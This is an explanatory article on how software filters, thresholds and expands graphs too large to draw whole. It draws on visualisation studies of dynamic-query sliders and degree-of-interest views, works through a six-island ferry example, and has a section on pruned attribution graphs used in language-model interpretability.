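# Filtering and expanding graphs too large to display whole

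## What does it mean to show only part of a graph?

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of items and the links between them. Friendships on a social network form a graph, and so do citations between court rulings, calls between the functions of a program, and the steps by which a language model gets from a prompt to its next word. Many such graphs have thousands or millions of items, too many to read in one drawing, so software for exploring graphs uses a rule to choose which part to show. The rule may be a slider that hides weak links, a search followed by clicks that bring in more neighbours, or a threshold on an importance score. A reader's conclusions then depend on the rule as well as the data. This is an old problem in information visualisation. It now also matters in AI interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside AI models, because researchers there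 read graphs that an algorithm has already cut down.

### Six islands

A graph can represent six islands, A to F, with ferries between some of them. Each island is a node and each ferry route is an edge. Each edge's weight is the number of sailings a week: A–B has 20, A–C 15, B–C 12, C–D 2, D–E 18 and D–F 9. These edges have no direction because ferries run both ways, whereas a citation between court rulings has a direction because the later ruling cites the earlier one.

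The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it, so C has degree 3 and F has degree 1. A node's neighbourhood is the set of nodes one edge away. A's neighbourhood is B and C, and extending it to two steps adds D. A path is a chain of edges. The shortest path from A to F is A–C–D–F, and a longer one also passes through B. The edge C–D is the weakest in this graph and the only one connecting A, B and C to D, E and F.

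### Why not draw everything, or everything nearby?

Visualisation researchers call a drawing a "hairball" when so many lines overlap that nobody can follow them. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a computing background to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 drawings of 25 to 175 nodes. With six edges per node, participants failed in more than half of the trials once the graph had 50 nodes; with two edges per node, this happened above 100 nodes. Physiological signs of mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell, probably because people gave up. These thresholds are rough guides, since the study used one type of artificial graph, one layout method and one task. Someone who only wants to spot a cluster may well cope with more nodes.

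There is little evidence on bigger drawings. In *Exploring the Limits of Complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) reviewed 152 experiments on drawings of this kind and found that three quarters used graphs of at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Experiments on "large" graphs mostly tested small views of them, since 20 of the 24 experiments with more than 500 nodes tested tools that pull out part of the graph. Most papers on large graphs did not report how many nodes participants saw at once.

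Many readers want only part of the graph. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, van Ham and Perer (2009) give the example of a fraud analyst who wants the connections around one bank account. Showing everything within two steps of that account doesn't solve the size problem, because neighbourhoods grow very fast. In *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2011) analysed all 721 million people then active on Facebook. A user with 100 friends had on average 27,500 distinct friends of friends. If each of those friends had also had 100 friends, the figure could not have passed 9,900. It was higher because popular people are on many friend lists, so a user's friends tend to have more friends than average. Within a few more steps the neighbourhood covers nearly the whole graph, since 92% of all pairs of users were within five steps of each other. Citation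 graphs behave in much the same way. Van Ham and Perer counted 2,345 nodes within two steps of a single US court ruling, too many for a usable drawing.

### Three families of rule

The most familiar rule is to filter by attribute. *GuidelineExplorer* (2024), a guide to design advice for graph drawings, defines this task as finding the nodes or edges whose attached data satisfy given conditions. Filtering then hides the rest without changing the underlying data. In *Helveg* (2025), a tool that draws diagrams of software, users can match names by plain text, by pattern or with their own code. They can then isolate the matches, which removes the rest from the diagram, or highlight the matches and grey out the rest, which reminds readers that the other nodes are there.

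The user of such a filter chooses the condition, but the designer has already decided, usually out of the user's sight, which attributes can be filtered and what happens to an edge when only one of its ends matches. Suppose only islands A and F have hospitals, and someone filters for islands with a hospital. The drawing shows two islands and no ferry, although a patient can get from one to the other in three sailings. It correctly shows which islands have hospitals but is badly wrong about travel between them.

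Another approach is to search and then expand. The user types a query, picks one result as the focus node, and asks for the hidden neighbours of any visible node that looks promising. The user controls where to start and which nodes to expand, but a ranking formula usually determines which neighbours appear. In van Ham and Perer's browser for legal citations, each click adds a fixed number of the highest-scoring neighbours. Lower-ranked ones stay hidden until the user clicks again, and many users will have formed a view of the case by then.

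A threshold keeps only the nodes or edges that score high enough. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing graphs of language models, keeps only the neurons whose estimated contribution to the output exceeds a set value. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers two versions for its graphs of model errors. The view can keep every edge whose weight is above a fixed number, or keep the strongest edges until they add up to a chosen share of the total weight.

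The two versions can give different pictures of the same data. In the island example, a fixed threshold of five sailings removes only C–D. A rule that keeps 80% of all sailings keeps only A–B, D–E, A–C and B–C, so it also removes F's only ferry. Either way, the user controls one number, but the designer has chosen what the score measures, which may well matter more.

Real systems mix these families. The legal browser ranks neighbours by a score that depends partly on the search terms, so its expansion includes a threshold-like rule.

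### Removing nodes, edges or paths

The effect of a rule also depends on whether it removes nodes, edges or paths. Removing node D takes its three edges with it, which leaves E and F with no ferry. Removing only the edge C–D keeps all six islands but splits them into two groups with no route between them. Removing the path A–B–C would forbid only that through journey, and both ferries would keep running for everyone else.

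Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, draw the same distinction for ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see what changes. Ablation alters the computation, whereas filtering alters only the view. Ablating a node affects everything downstream of it, ablating an edge affects the input of one receiving node, and ablating a path isolates one chain of interactions from input to output. Path ablation is the most precise of the three. It is also the least practical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In the simplest case, where a signal at each layer either passes through one component or skips it, ten layers give 1,024 paths and twenty give more than a million. Miller and colleagues left path experiments out of their study.

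Filtering can disconnect a graph. The edge C–D carries 2 of the 76 weekly sailings, under 3% of the total weight, but removing it splits the graph in half. In a tree, where every node except the root has a single parent, designers can prevent this by ensuring that no node scores higher than its parent. Any threshold then leaves one connected piece. Van Ham and Perer point out that this isn't guaranteed in general graphs, since an important node may be reachable only through several unimportant ones.

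Some systems then remove the fragments left by pruning, which means deleting the low-scoring nodes and edges before anyone reads the graph. Tan and colleagues keep only the nodes that still have a path to the model's final prediction. If we do the same to the islands, with a threshold of five sailings and F as the destination, D, E and F remain, and we lose A, B and C along with the busiest ferry. The result is connected only because this step removed everything that couldn't reach F, so a reader would be wrong to take the connectedness as a finding about the islands.

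### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a directed graph that shows, for one prompt, how much each active part of a language model contributed to later parts and to the output. The AI company Anthropic released software for making these graphs in 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, says that they "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

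A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the information at each token. The perceptron's neurons make poor nodes for a readable graph because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the perceptrons, with a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any moment. These units are the features. Each stands for a direction in the model's internal activity and tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the inside of an acronym.

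Replacing the perceptrons with the features produces a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the features failed to reproduce and hold the attention patterns and one rescaling step at their values from the original run. The adjusted copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may still do so by a different mechanism.

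The graph of this adjusted copy has four kinds of node:

- input tokens, the pieces of the prompt;
- features that are active on the prompt;
- error nodes, which stand for the activity that the features fail to reproduce, and which have no incoming edges and no readable meaning;
- outputs, the candidate next tokens.

The weight of an edge is the activity of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection to its target. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input, which is true of few other kinds of graph. For example, if a feature receives 3 from an input token, 1.5 from another feature and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 4. If that is enough to make the feature active, its activity is also 4. Hiding the edge with weight 1.5 leaves visible edges that add up to 2.5, although the feature's total input is still 4.

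In one worked example, the model has to complete the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, after the letter N, and it writes "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the right initials, and these feed the output.

Some of the computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" contributing to the prediction "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Newer versions try to include this information. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* describes graphs with an additional type of node for attention.

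The graphs are also large. About a hundred features are active at each token, and Ameisen and colleagues report that the number of edges can reach the millions even for a short prompt. Their pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output and typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, which is within that range, has about 67 edges per node, whereas the densest drawings that were too difficult for participants in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' study had six.

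Graphs of other models are similar in size. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces single features of an image generator, starting with graphs of around 10,000 nodes. Merging copies of the same feature at different positions leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning then removes more than half of those. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which uses Google's small open language model Gemma-2-2B, keeping 70% of the influence on the output left about 585 features, and keeping 40% left 40 to 80 nodes.

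Even a pruned graph is usually too big to take in at once, so the reader has to select again. The interface that Ameisen and colleagues built lets a researcher click from node to node, pin the interesting ones and merge similar features into groups called supernodes. They made the simplified diagrams in their paper this way. This manual work can take a researcher one to two hours per graph, so Patel and colleagues had another language model do the grouping.

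## How do slider filters work, and what did the first experiments show?

A slider filter hides every item whose value for some attribute falls outside a range the user sets. If the display updates immediately as the slider moves, the filter is a dynamic query. Researchers at the University of Maryland built and tested early versions around 1992, on a map of homes for sale and on the periodic table of elements. Developers later added the same controls to graph software. Hiding a node in a graph also affects its neighbours, and the early experiments did not test how people cope with that.

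### From the slider to the display

*The Dynamic HomeFinder* (Williamson and Shneiderman, 1992) describes a program for house hunters that shows homes as yellow dots on a map of Washington, DC. Next to the map are sliders for price, number of bedrooms and distance from work, and buttons for features such as a garage. Each slider sets a range on one attribute. Whenever the user moves a slider, the program redraws the map to show only the homes that satisfy every control, which is a logical AND.

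Shneiderman (1994), in *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking*, gives the time between moving a slider and seeing the new display as 100 milliseconds or less. In his experience, delays of more than two or three tenths of a second distract people, though he had no precise measurements. At 100 milliseconds, a user can try dozens of settings in a few seconds and undo any of them by sliding back.

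The HomeFinder paper follows an imaginary professor who wants a house with at least four bedrooms within five miles of her new university. She sets the price limit at $140,000, the cost of a modest home where she used to live, and too few dots remain. When she drags the limit up to $220,000, many reappear. Williamson and Shneiderman call this the all-or-nothing problem. People who don't know what a database contains alternate between queries that return far too much and ones that return almost nothing. A slider lets them recover quickly from such queries, though it doesn't prevent them.

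Sliders are combined with AND, so an object must satisfy all of them, and using several can leave no results. *VTDP Dynamic Queries*, a design guide, assumes that each slider can cut its range to a tenth of the original, so five sliders are enough to search 100,000 objects. If the attributes are unrelated, five such cuts leave about one object, and a sixth will probably leave none. Users also can't search for houses that are either cheap or close to work without running two searches, one after the other.

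### The HomeFinder experiment

Williamson and Shneiderman tested the program on 18 psychology undergraduates, using data on 944 imaginary homes. Each student used three interfaces: the sliders and map, a commercial program called Q&A that accepted questions typed in English, and paper listings in three sort orders. The students did five kinds of task, each timed until they gave the correct answer. The mean times, in seconds, were as follows.

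| Task | Sliders and map | Typed English | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a simple fact, such as the price of the cheapest apartment | 46.3 | 93.0 | 30.6 |
| Find the neighbourhood with, say, the most expensive houses | 72.5 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Find a home that meets several conditions | 57.6 | 144.8 | 125.1 |
| Find a trend, such as where prices are high | 125.3 | 227.9 | 193.4 |
| Find exceptions to a trend | 58.8 | 189.9 | 135.8 |

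The interfaces differed significantly (p < 0.005) on every task except the second. Paper was fastest on the first task, since a list sorted by price makes the cheapest apartment quick to find, so Williamson and Shneiderman overstate the result when they report an advantage for sliders on all tasks but one. Shneiderman's 1994 summary is more careful and reports a significant advantage for sliders over both alternatives only on the three hardest tasks.

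The table probably understates the gap on the trend task, because the experimenters stopped each attempt at four minutes, and more than half of the students had not found the trend with typed English by then. Students also liked the sliders best, with a mean satisfaction score of 110 out of 140, against 84 for paper and 68 for Q&A.

But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the sliders. Only the slider version had a map, which obviously helps someone looking for expensive neighbourhoods. Q&A was also a weak comparison because it misinterpreted questions, and students had to retype a whole query to correct it.

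### The periodic-table experiment

The other 1992 study, *Dynamic Queries for Information Exploration* by Ahlberg, Williamson and Shneiderman, tested the sliders separately from the coloured display. It gave 18 chemistry students three ways to search the elements by six properties, such as atomic mass and ionisation energy. In the first, they moved sliders below a periodic table, in which matching elements turned red and the rest stayed light grey. In the second, they saw the same coloured table but typed numbers into a form. In the third, they typed numbers and got a text list of matching elements, and had a printed periodic table beside them.

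Each student answered five questions per version, taking a mean total of 412.0 seconds with sliders, 709.5 with the form and coloured table, and 1,093.6 with the form and text. The sliders were significantly faster than the form with the coloured table (p < 0.005) and the form with text (p < 0.001). Replacing the text with the coloured table saved 384 seconds, and replacing the form with sliders saved another 298. This fits the experimenters' view that the picture matters most and the sliders also help.

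The results varied by task. Sliders worked better than the form with the same picture on three of the five tasks. They made no significant difference when students compared two elements or looked for a general trend, perhaps because many already knew the trend from class. On the task that combined several conditions, students were on average 37.4 seconds faster with the text list than with the coloured table and a form, although this difference wasn't significant. Students struggled to notice one element changing colour among many, and some leaned back from the screen to see the whole table. With the text version, they could check whether the list had become shorter.

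Students were no more satisfied with sliders than with the form and picture. Some asked for a way to type an exact value, and three who had trouble with the mouse preferred the form. Ahlberg and colleagues also counted errors, but they report significant results only for time and satisfaction. Both 1992 studies therefore show that students found answers faster, mostly on small, well-defined questions. Neither study tested whether sliders lead people to better conclusions about data they don't know.

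### Controls that limit one another

*Visual Information Seeking* (Ahlberg and Shneiderman, 1994) extended the idea to data with no natural map. Its FilmFinder draws each film as a coloured spot, with year on one axis and popularity on the other. A slider with two handles sets the minimum and maximum length, and other sliders move through alphabetical lists of titles, actors and directors. When fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear. The paper describes a prototype but reports no experiment. *Dynamic queries, starfield displays, and the path to Spotfire* (Shneiderman, 1999) recounts how Ahlberg turned the design into a commercial product, which 16 of the 20 big pharmaceutical companies adopted.

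FilmFinder made the all-or-nothing problem worse, because most pairs of names have no film in common. According to Ahlberg and Truvé's *Tight Coupling*, it contains 1,838 titles, 5,468 actors and 1,463 directors, and allows more than 10¹⁵ sequences of settings, nearly all of which end in an empty screen. The remedy is tight coupling, in which setting one control limits the options available in the others.

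Their appendix illustrates it with four films. *Passion of Anna* and *Virgin Spring* are Bergman dramas with the actor von Sydow, *Fanny and Alexander* is a Bergman drama with Björnstrand, and *Dune* is a science fiction film by Lynch with von Sydow. A user who picks drama can then choose only Bergman as director, because no Lynch film remains. The actor slider still offers both actors. If the user picks von Sydow, the title slider shrinks to *Passion of Anna* and *Virgin Spring*. Björnstrand stays available on the actor slider until the user moves to another control, so the user can switch actors without first undoing the choice.

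Tight coupling doesn't prevent every empty result. Suppose the remaining films last 80, 90 and 170 minutes. The length slider runs from 80 to 170, but a user who narrows it to 100–160 sees nothing. When this happens, Ahlberg and Truvé grey out every control except the one that caused the problem. Tight coupling also doesn't help when a query returns too few results. In their test, people couldn't readily tell which condition to relax.

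In that test, eight participants searched a Swedish employment database with and without tight coupling while thinking aloud. Without the coupling, empty results were a major problem, and some people responded to an empty screen by adding more conditions. All eight preferred the coupled version. The study was small and looked at the kinds of mistakes people make, but did not compare how long the searches took.

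It also found that coupling could confuse participants. Some tasks named a profession that didn't belong to the category they had just chosen. The coupled version offered only possible choices, so the profession disappeared from the list, along with the evidence that it belonged elsewhere. In the uncoupled version, participants could find the profession and see more easily that it belonged to another category. Some participants were also unsure whether they or the system had moved a slider.

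### What changes when the items have links

Homes and chemical elements don't have edges, so a filter can hide one without changing the others. In a graph, hiding a node also hides its edges, as happened with island D in the previous section. Knotviz's *Filter*, the documentation of a current graph viewer, describes this behaviour.

A population slider that hides D therefore also removes 29 of the 76 weekly ferry sailings, which the user did not ask to filter. The degree of C falls from 3 to 2, and the graph splits into three components (pieces with no path between them): A, B and C together; E alone; and F alone.

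Sliders on degree have another difficulty, because hiding some nodes reduces the number of visible links on others. If the user asks for islands with at least two routes, E and F disappear. D stays because it has three routes in the full graph, but only its route to C is still visible. If the program recomputes the degrees and filters again, D disappears too, leaving A, B and C. Both results are legitimate. The first shows the islands with at least two routes in the full graph, and the second shows those with at least two routes to one another. A user who doesn't know which rule the program follows can easily misread the picture.

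The order of filters can also matter in a graph, unlike in a table, where each row passes or fails on its own. In the island example, suppose a user first removes routes with fewer than five sailings and then keeps only islands with a degree of at least 3. Nothing is left, because C and D each lost a route in the first step. In the opposite order, C and D both remain, with no ferry between them.

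Measures of a node's position are even more sensitive. *Balancing Systematic and Flexible Exploration of Social Networks* (Perer and Shneiderman, 2006) presents SocialAction, a program that ranks nodes by such measures and filters them with a two-handled slider. One measure is betweenness, which reflects how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. In an example network of 97 terrorist groups and countries, edges link groups to the countries where they carried out attacks. When the user sets the minimum betweenness to 1,000, the nodes below it fade and lose their labels. The user can also remove them completely.

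SocialAction can also isolate a subgroup and recompute the rankings as if that subgroup were the whole graph. In the island graph, C is on the shortest paths between six pairs of islands, since A and B each reach D, E and F through it. If an analyst isolates A, B and C, no shortest path runs through C, because A and B have a direct ferry. An analyst might want either figure, but C is a gatekeeper only in the full graph.

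Colours can shift in the same way. In a tutorial for the graph program Gephi, Levallois describes an option that fits the ranking scale to the values in the current time window. If an attribute runs from 0 to 100 in the whole network but only to 20 in the window, a node with a value of 20 moves to the top of the scale. Levallois warns that nodes without edges in the current window may flicker around in the animation, and suggests hiding them with another filter.

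### Should the drawing move?

Designers must also decide whether the remaining nodes should keep their places after filtering, a choice that hardly arises with tables and maps. Many graph programs use a force-directed layout, which treats edges like springs that pull connected nodes together. Filtering removes some of these springs. If the nodes stay where they were, the user can compare the views before and after, but some nodes will be close together because of edges that are no longer visible. If the program computes a new layout, the distances reflect the visible edges, but the user has to find everything again.

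Perer and Shneiderman keep node positions fixed by default. When the user switches from the attacks of 1988 to those of 1989, each group stays where it was in the layout of all years together. The user can request a new layout with fewer crossings, and the nodes then glide to their new positions.

In *Interactive Network Exploration to Derive Insights*, Shneiderman and Dunne show how filtering and layout can work together. They use NodeXL, a free program that can filter by node and edge values, graph measures and even layout positions. Their example has 100 US senators and 4,950 edges, one for every possible pair, each with a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two senators voted in 2007. Every senator therefore has degree 99, and the drawing is a thick tangle. Keeping only edges with scores above 0.65 reveals the two parties, with three Republicans, Snowe, Collins and Specter, close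 to the Democrats. Specter changed party in 2009, which suggests that the picture reflects a real pattern. Still, the filter created much of the visible structure. Degree was the same for everyone before filtering, but now it counts the colleagues whose voting similarity to a senator is above 0.65. A different threshold would give different degrees and perhaps different groups, and some patterns in filtered graphs depend more on the threshold than on the data.

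Large graphs also make the time limit harder to meet. Cytoscape, a widely used network program, updates filters live by default on smaller networks but turns this off for larger ones unless the user overrides it, according to the manual section *Finding and Filtering Nodes and Edges*. With live updates off, the user sets a value, presses a button and waits, which is closer to the form in the periodic-table study than to its sliders.

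The evidence on whether slider filters help people read graphs comes from case studies rather than controlled experiments. Perer and Shneiderman argued that small user studies can't easily replicate serious network analysis, and in *Integrating Statistics and Visualization* they evaluated SocialAction through four long-term case studies with experts who brought their own data. Such studies can show that experts find a tool useful, but they don't give a figure comparable to the 42% that sliders saved over the form with the same picture. There is little reason to expect that 42% saving to carry over to graphs.

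One experiment bears on whether to fade items or remove them, though it used lists of computer files. Shneiderman reports that 18 people worked faster when non-matching lines disappeared than when the program merely marked the matching ones. This held for directories of about 60 entries, which took up two screens, but not for those that fitted on one. Removal saves scrolling in a list, but in a graph it also removes the context that faded nodes would keep.

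### Drawing the data on the slider

A plain slider shows only the lowest and highest values, so the user can't tell whether a small movement will hide three items or three thousand. *Scented Widgets* (Willett, Heer and Agrawala, 2007) adds small charts to ordinary controls to help users judge this. Its rebuilt HomeFinder, for San Francisco apartments, has bars along the rent slider that show how many apartments there are at each price. Ahlberg and Truvé had already recommended something similar for their sliders, following earlier work by Eick. The query preview that Shneiderman describes for NASA's environmental databases is cruder and gives only the size of the result.

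The bars near the handle matter most when setting a threshold. If 20 of the 4,950 Senate edges had scores between 0.63 and 0.67, moving the threshold within that range would hardly change the drawing. If 900 did, choosing 0.65 over 0.63 could change which senators appear connected. The same concern applies to an attribution graph, where a node just below the threshold disappears as completely as one that contributed almost nothing.

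It is sensible to think that a chart of the data would help people choose a threshold, but the experiment in *Scented Widgets* didn't test this. Its 28 students explored data on the US labour force, and the bars on their controls showed how often earlier users had visited or commented on each view. In the first of three rounds, students who saw visit counts made 4.1 new discoveries on average, against 1.9 for those with plain controls. The advantage disappeared in later rounds, and the comparison by round left out one of the three tasks because it offered few discoveries. *Empirical Comparison of Dynamic Query Sliders and Brushing Histograms* (2003) comes somewhat closer to testing the idea. With a geographic tool, sliders worked better for simple range tasks, and separate bar charts linked to the map worked better for trends and relations between attributes.

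The bars also count edges without showing what each one connects, which matters in a graph. On a slider for weekly sailings, C–D would add one to the bar at 2, and B–C would add one to the bar at 12. Raising the minimum from 2 to 3 removes C–D, which splits the graph as before. Raising it from 12 to 13 removes B–C but doesn't split the graph further, because travellers between B and C can still go through A.

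## How does a system choose which neighbours of a search result to show?

Someone who picks a court ruling from search results needs a view that depends on that choice, which a slider doesn't provide because it applies the same condition to every node. Such views are often based on the degree of interest, a score that combines a node's general importance with its closeness to the focus node, here the chosen ruling. *Generalized Fisheye Views* (Furnas, 1986) proposed the score for program files, menus and other hierarchies, and van Ham and Perer adapted it to general graphs in 2009.

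### Importance minus distance

When Furnas was writing, a computer screen might show only 24 lines of text, so a programmer could see about a dozen lines on either side of the current one, with little to show where they were in the file. Furnas compared his solution to a fisheye lens, which shows nearby things in detail and distant things small. He also had in mind a well-known poster of the United States as a New Yorker sees it, with Manhattan drawn street by street and the rest of the country reduced to a few landmarks.

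People seem to know about things roughly according to how important and how near they are. When Furnas asked people in Texas and New Jersey to list ten US states that a newly arrived child should know about, both groups named major ones such as California, but Texans added Arkansas and New Jerseyans added Connecticut. Similarly, the 12 newspapers he examined covered local garbage strikes but included distant events only if they were much more important.

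His formula sets the two considerations against each other:

DOI(x | y) = API(x) − D(x, y)

Here y is the focus node, x is any other node, and D is the distance between them. API, or "a priori importance", is how much x matters wherever the user is. The program shows every node whose score reaches a threshold.

In a tree, Furnas takes a node's importance to be minus its number of steps from the root, on the assumption that higher levels matter more. His worked example has 40 nodes, with three children under each node above the bottom level. The focus is at the bottom, three steps from the root. The root, the focus and the two nodes between them all score −3, because each one's distances to the root and to the focus add up to three. Each step off this line adds one to both distances, which lowers the score by 2.

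| Threshold | Nodes in view | Number |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | The focus and its ancestors | 4 |
| −5 | Also the other children of those ancestors | 10 |
| −7 | Also the children of the nodes just added | 22 |
| −9 | The whole tree | 40 |

No node in this tree scores higher than its parent, so the view is always connected. Furnas applied the same rule to a short calculator program. With the focus on one line of a loop, the view omitted the arithmetic in the neighbouring block and instead showed the statements that enclosed the loop, up to the start of the program.

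Furnas tested the idea on 20 people with an unfamiliar botanical classification. They saw views of two places in it and had to decide which place came first. With two ordinary 22-line windows they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. With one ordinary and one fisheye view they reached 64%, and with two fisheye views 75%. Furnas attributed the improvement to the fisheye views containing the structural information needed to answer the question, so the task somewhat favoured them. A list of each line's ancestors might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

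He also recorded cases that his formula doesn't cover. Newspapers ran human-interest stories from almost anywhere, and people who had lived in two states knew the surroundings of both.

In *DOITrees Revisited*, Heer and Card dealt with the second of these by allowing several focus nodes at once. Their program displays trees of around a million nodes, and one of their examples is a web directory with over 600,000 categories. When a node falls below the threshold, everything beneath it must too. This keeps the view connected, and it lets the program handle such large trees because it never has to check the nodes beneath. Two older methods needed more than 100 milliseconds once a tree had about 30,000 nodes.

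In Heer and Card's program, a small graphic replaces each hidden branch and shows roughly how large it is. Users can also make every search hit a focus node. If that opens too many branches, they can use a slider to reduce the view first to the hits and their ancestors, then to the hits and the nodes where their branches meet.

### Why a general graph needs more than a threshold

Citations between court rulings don't form a tree, since a ruling can cite many others and there is no root from which to measure importance. Van Ham and Perer therefore base a node's importance on its attributes or its position in the graph, such as its degree, and measure distance along the shortest path.

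The user also needs a way to find a focus node among hundreds of thousands, which earlier work on degree of interest had largely ignored. Van Ham and Perer start with a search. The list of results indicates how large the subgraph around each hit is, so that users don't pick a node with no connections. The search terms are also evidence of what the user wants, so the formula gets a third term for how well each node matches them:

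DOI(x | y, z) = API(x) + UI(x, z) + D(x, y)

UI stands for "user interest" and z for the search terms. Van Ham and Perer add the distance term, so its value must fall as distance grows.

Keeping only the nodes that score at or above a threshold can remove the focus and leave the other nodes disconnected. In a small example, the focus y has an importance of 0 and three neighbours: a with 1, c with 2 and d with 3. A fifth node, b, is connected to a and has an importance of 9. Each step from y lowers a node's score by 1, and the search term is left out. The scores are then 0 for y, 0 for a, 1 for c, 2 for d and 7 for b. A threshold of 1 removes y and a, and keeps b, c and d, which have no edges between them.

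Van Ham and Perer avoid this by growing the view outwards from the focus. They set a maximum number of nodes and look for the connected subgraph of that size, containing the focus, with the highest total interest. Checking every possible subgraph would take too long, so they use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revisits it:

1. Put the focus node on a list of candidates.
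2. Move the candidate with the highest score from the list into the view.
3. Add that node's neighbours to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the view is full or the list is empty.

Every node added to the view is a neighbour of one already there, so the result is always connected. Van Ham and Perer give the running time as proportional to S log S, where S is the size of the view, so a larger graph doesn't in itself slow the method down. But a node with thousands of neighbours adds work, because all of them join the list of candidates. Software for attribution graphs uses a similar greedy step.

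With room for three nodes, the algorithm picks y, then d, then c, for a total score of 3. Choosing y, a and b would give 7, but the algorithm can consider b only after choosing a, which it ranks last of the three neighbours.

### Spreading interest to the neighbours

The remedy is to let an important node raise the scores of the nodes around it, which van Ham and Perer call diffusion. Each node gets either its own importance or a fraction of its best neighbour's diffused importance, whichever is larger:

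API_diff(x) = max( API(x), max over neighbours n of δ · API_diff(n) / EI )

The diffusion factor δ is at least 0 and below 1. EI is a value for the edge between x and n, and a higher value means the edge is less worth following. A designer can use EI to make interest travel more easily along some edges than others, but δ divided by EI should stay below 1, or two neighbours could keep raising each other's scores without end. The search term spreads in the same way.

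With δ at 0.8 and every edge value at 1, b raises a to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Then a raises y to 5.76, and y raises both c and d to about 4.61.

| Node | Own importance | Steps from y | Score without diffusion | Importance after diffusion | Score with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7.20 | 6.20 |
| b | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9.00 | 7.00 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.61 | 3.61 |
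| d | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 | 3.61 |

The algorithm now takes y, a and b. In this graph, any diffusion factor above one third gives this result, because a then ranks above d. At 0.3, the algorithm would take y, d and a, and would need one more node to reach b.

But diffusion also gives nodes c and d the same score, even though they began with different importance. All of that score was passed back from b through a and y. If there were room for one more node, the program would have to choose between c and d arbitrarily.

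Diffusion can also lead the algorithm towards a node that it has no room to include. Suppose two dull nodes, each with an importance of 1, separate y from b. With δ at 0.8 and room for three nodes, the algorithm selects y and the two dull nodes, then runs out of room one step before b, the node that led it in this direction. Without diffusion, the view would contain y, d and c, which is arguably better.

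### Where to go next

The user can fix such a view by clicking nodes to expand it. In the last example, one click on the outer dull node would reveal b.

To help the user decide which node to click, Van Ham and Perer's program reuses the score to highlight the most promising directions, showing fewer than five so as not to overload people. Fading edges lead from visible nodes towards hidden ones, and edges that point to the same spot lead to the same hidden node. The program limits how many fading edges it draws, but it prints the exact number of neighbours on each node, so a user can tell that a case with four visible citations has 300 more.

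Still, the hints depend on the same score as the view. If the formula undervalues a node, the program leaves it out at the start, doesn't point to it afterwards, and puts it near the end of the queue when the user clicks. The number on the node doesn't depend on the ranking, but the user can't tell from it which neighbours are missing.

### Searching 300,000 court rulings

Van Ham and Perer tried the method on US federal court rulings, a graph of over 300,000 cases and 3.3 million citations. They gave Supreme Court cases and frequently cited cases higher general importance, and used the text-search score to measure each case's relevance to the search. They gave all edges the same value because the data had no information about individual citations. On a laptop, a search took about 15 seconds and a new view took up to three. That is slow compared with using a slider, but reasonable for a view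 that a lawyer then reads for several minutes.

In the first scenario, an analyst searches for "religion AND discrimination" and picks a 1980 ruling, Miller v. Texas State Board of Barber Examiners. Its two-step neighbourhood contains 2,345 cases, but the program draws only a small view, in which cases that match the search surround three Supreme Court decisions. One of these, McDonnell Douglas v. Green, is an early and important ruling on discrimination by employers. It doesn't match the search terms and has no direct citation link to the Miller ruling, so neither a text search nor a list of that ruling's citations would have found it. Expanding the highlighted edges then brings in two more Supreme Court cases on discrimination.

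The method can also help explain a link. A search for "abortion" leads to an asylum case, which for no obvious reason cites a Supreme Court decision about stock manipulation. The view includes two other abortion cases that cite the same decision. The analyst reads them and works out that all three cite the decision on the question of how far government bodies can interpret the law and set rules retroactively.

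In one scenario, the view reveals that an analyst chose the wrong starting point. The analyst, who is interested in the biological theory, searches for "evolution" and picks a recent result, Rockstead v. Crystal Lake. The view contains a cluster of cases about evolution and creationism, but they are seven steps away, which is very far in a graph where two steps can take in thousands of cases. A closer look shows that the ruling concerns the "evolution of common law".

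### Changing the weights

That last result depended on the sliders in van Ham and Perer's program, which control how much each part of the score counts. The analyst had raised the weight of the search match and lowered the weight of distance. With a normal penalty for distance, the cases seven steps away would probably not have appeared. The analyst would have seen a plausible set of nearby rulings and might have taken longer to notice the mistake.

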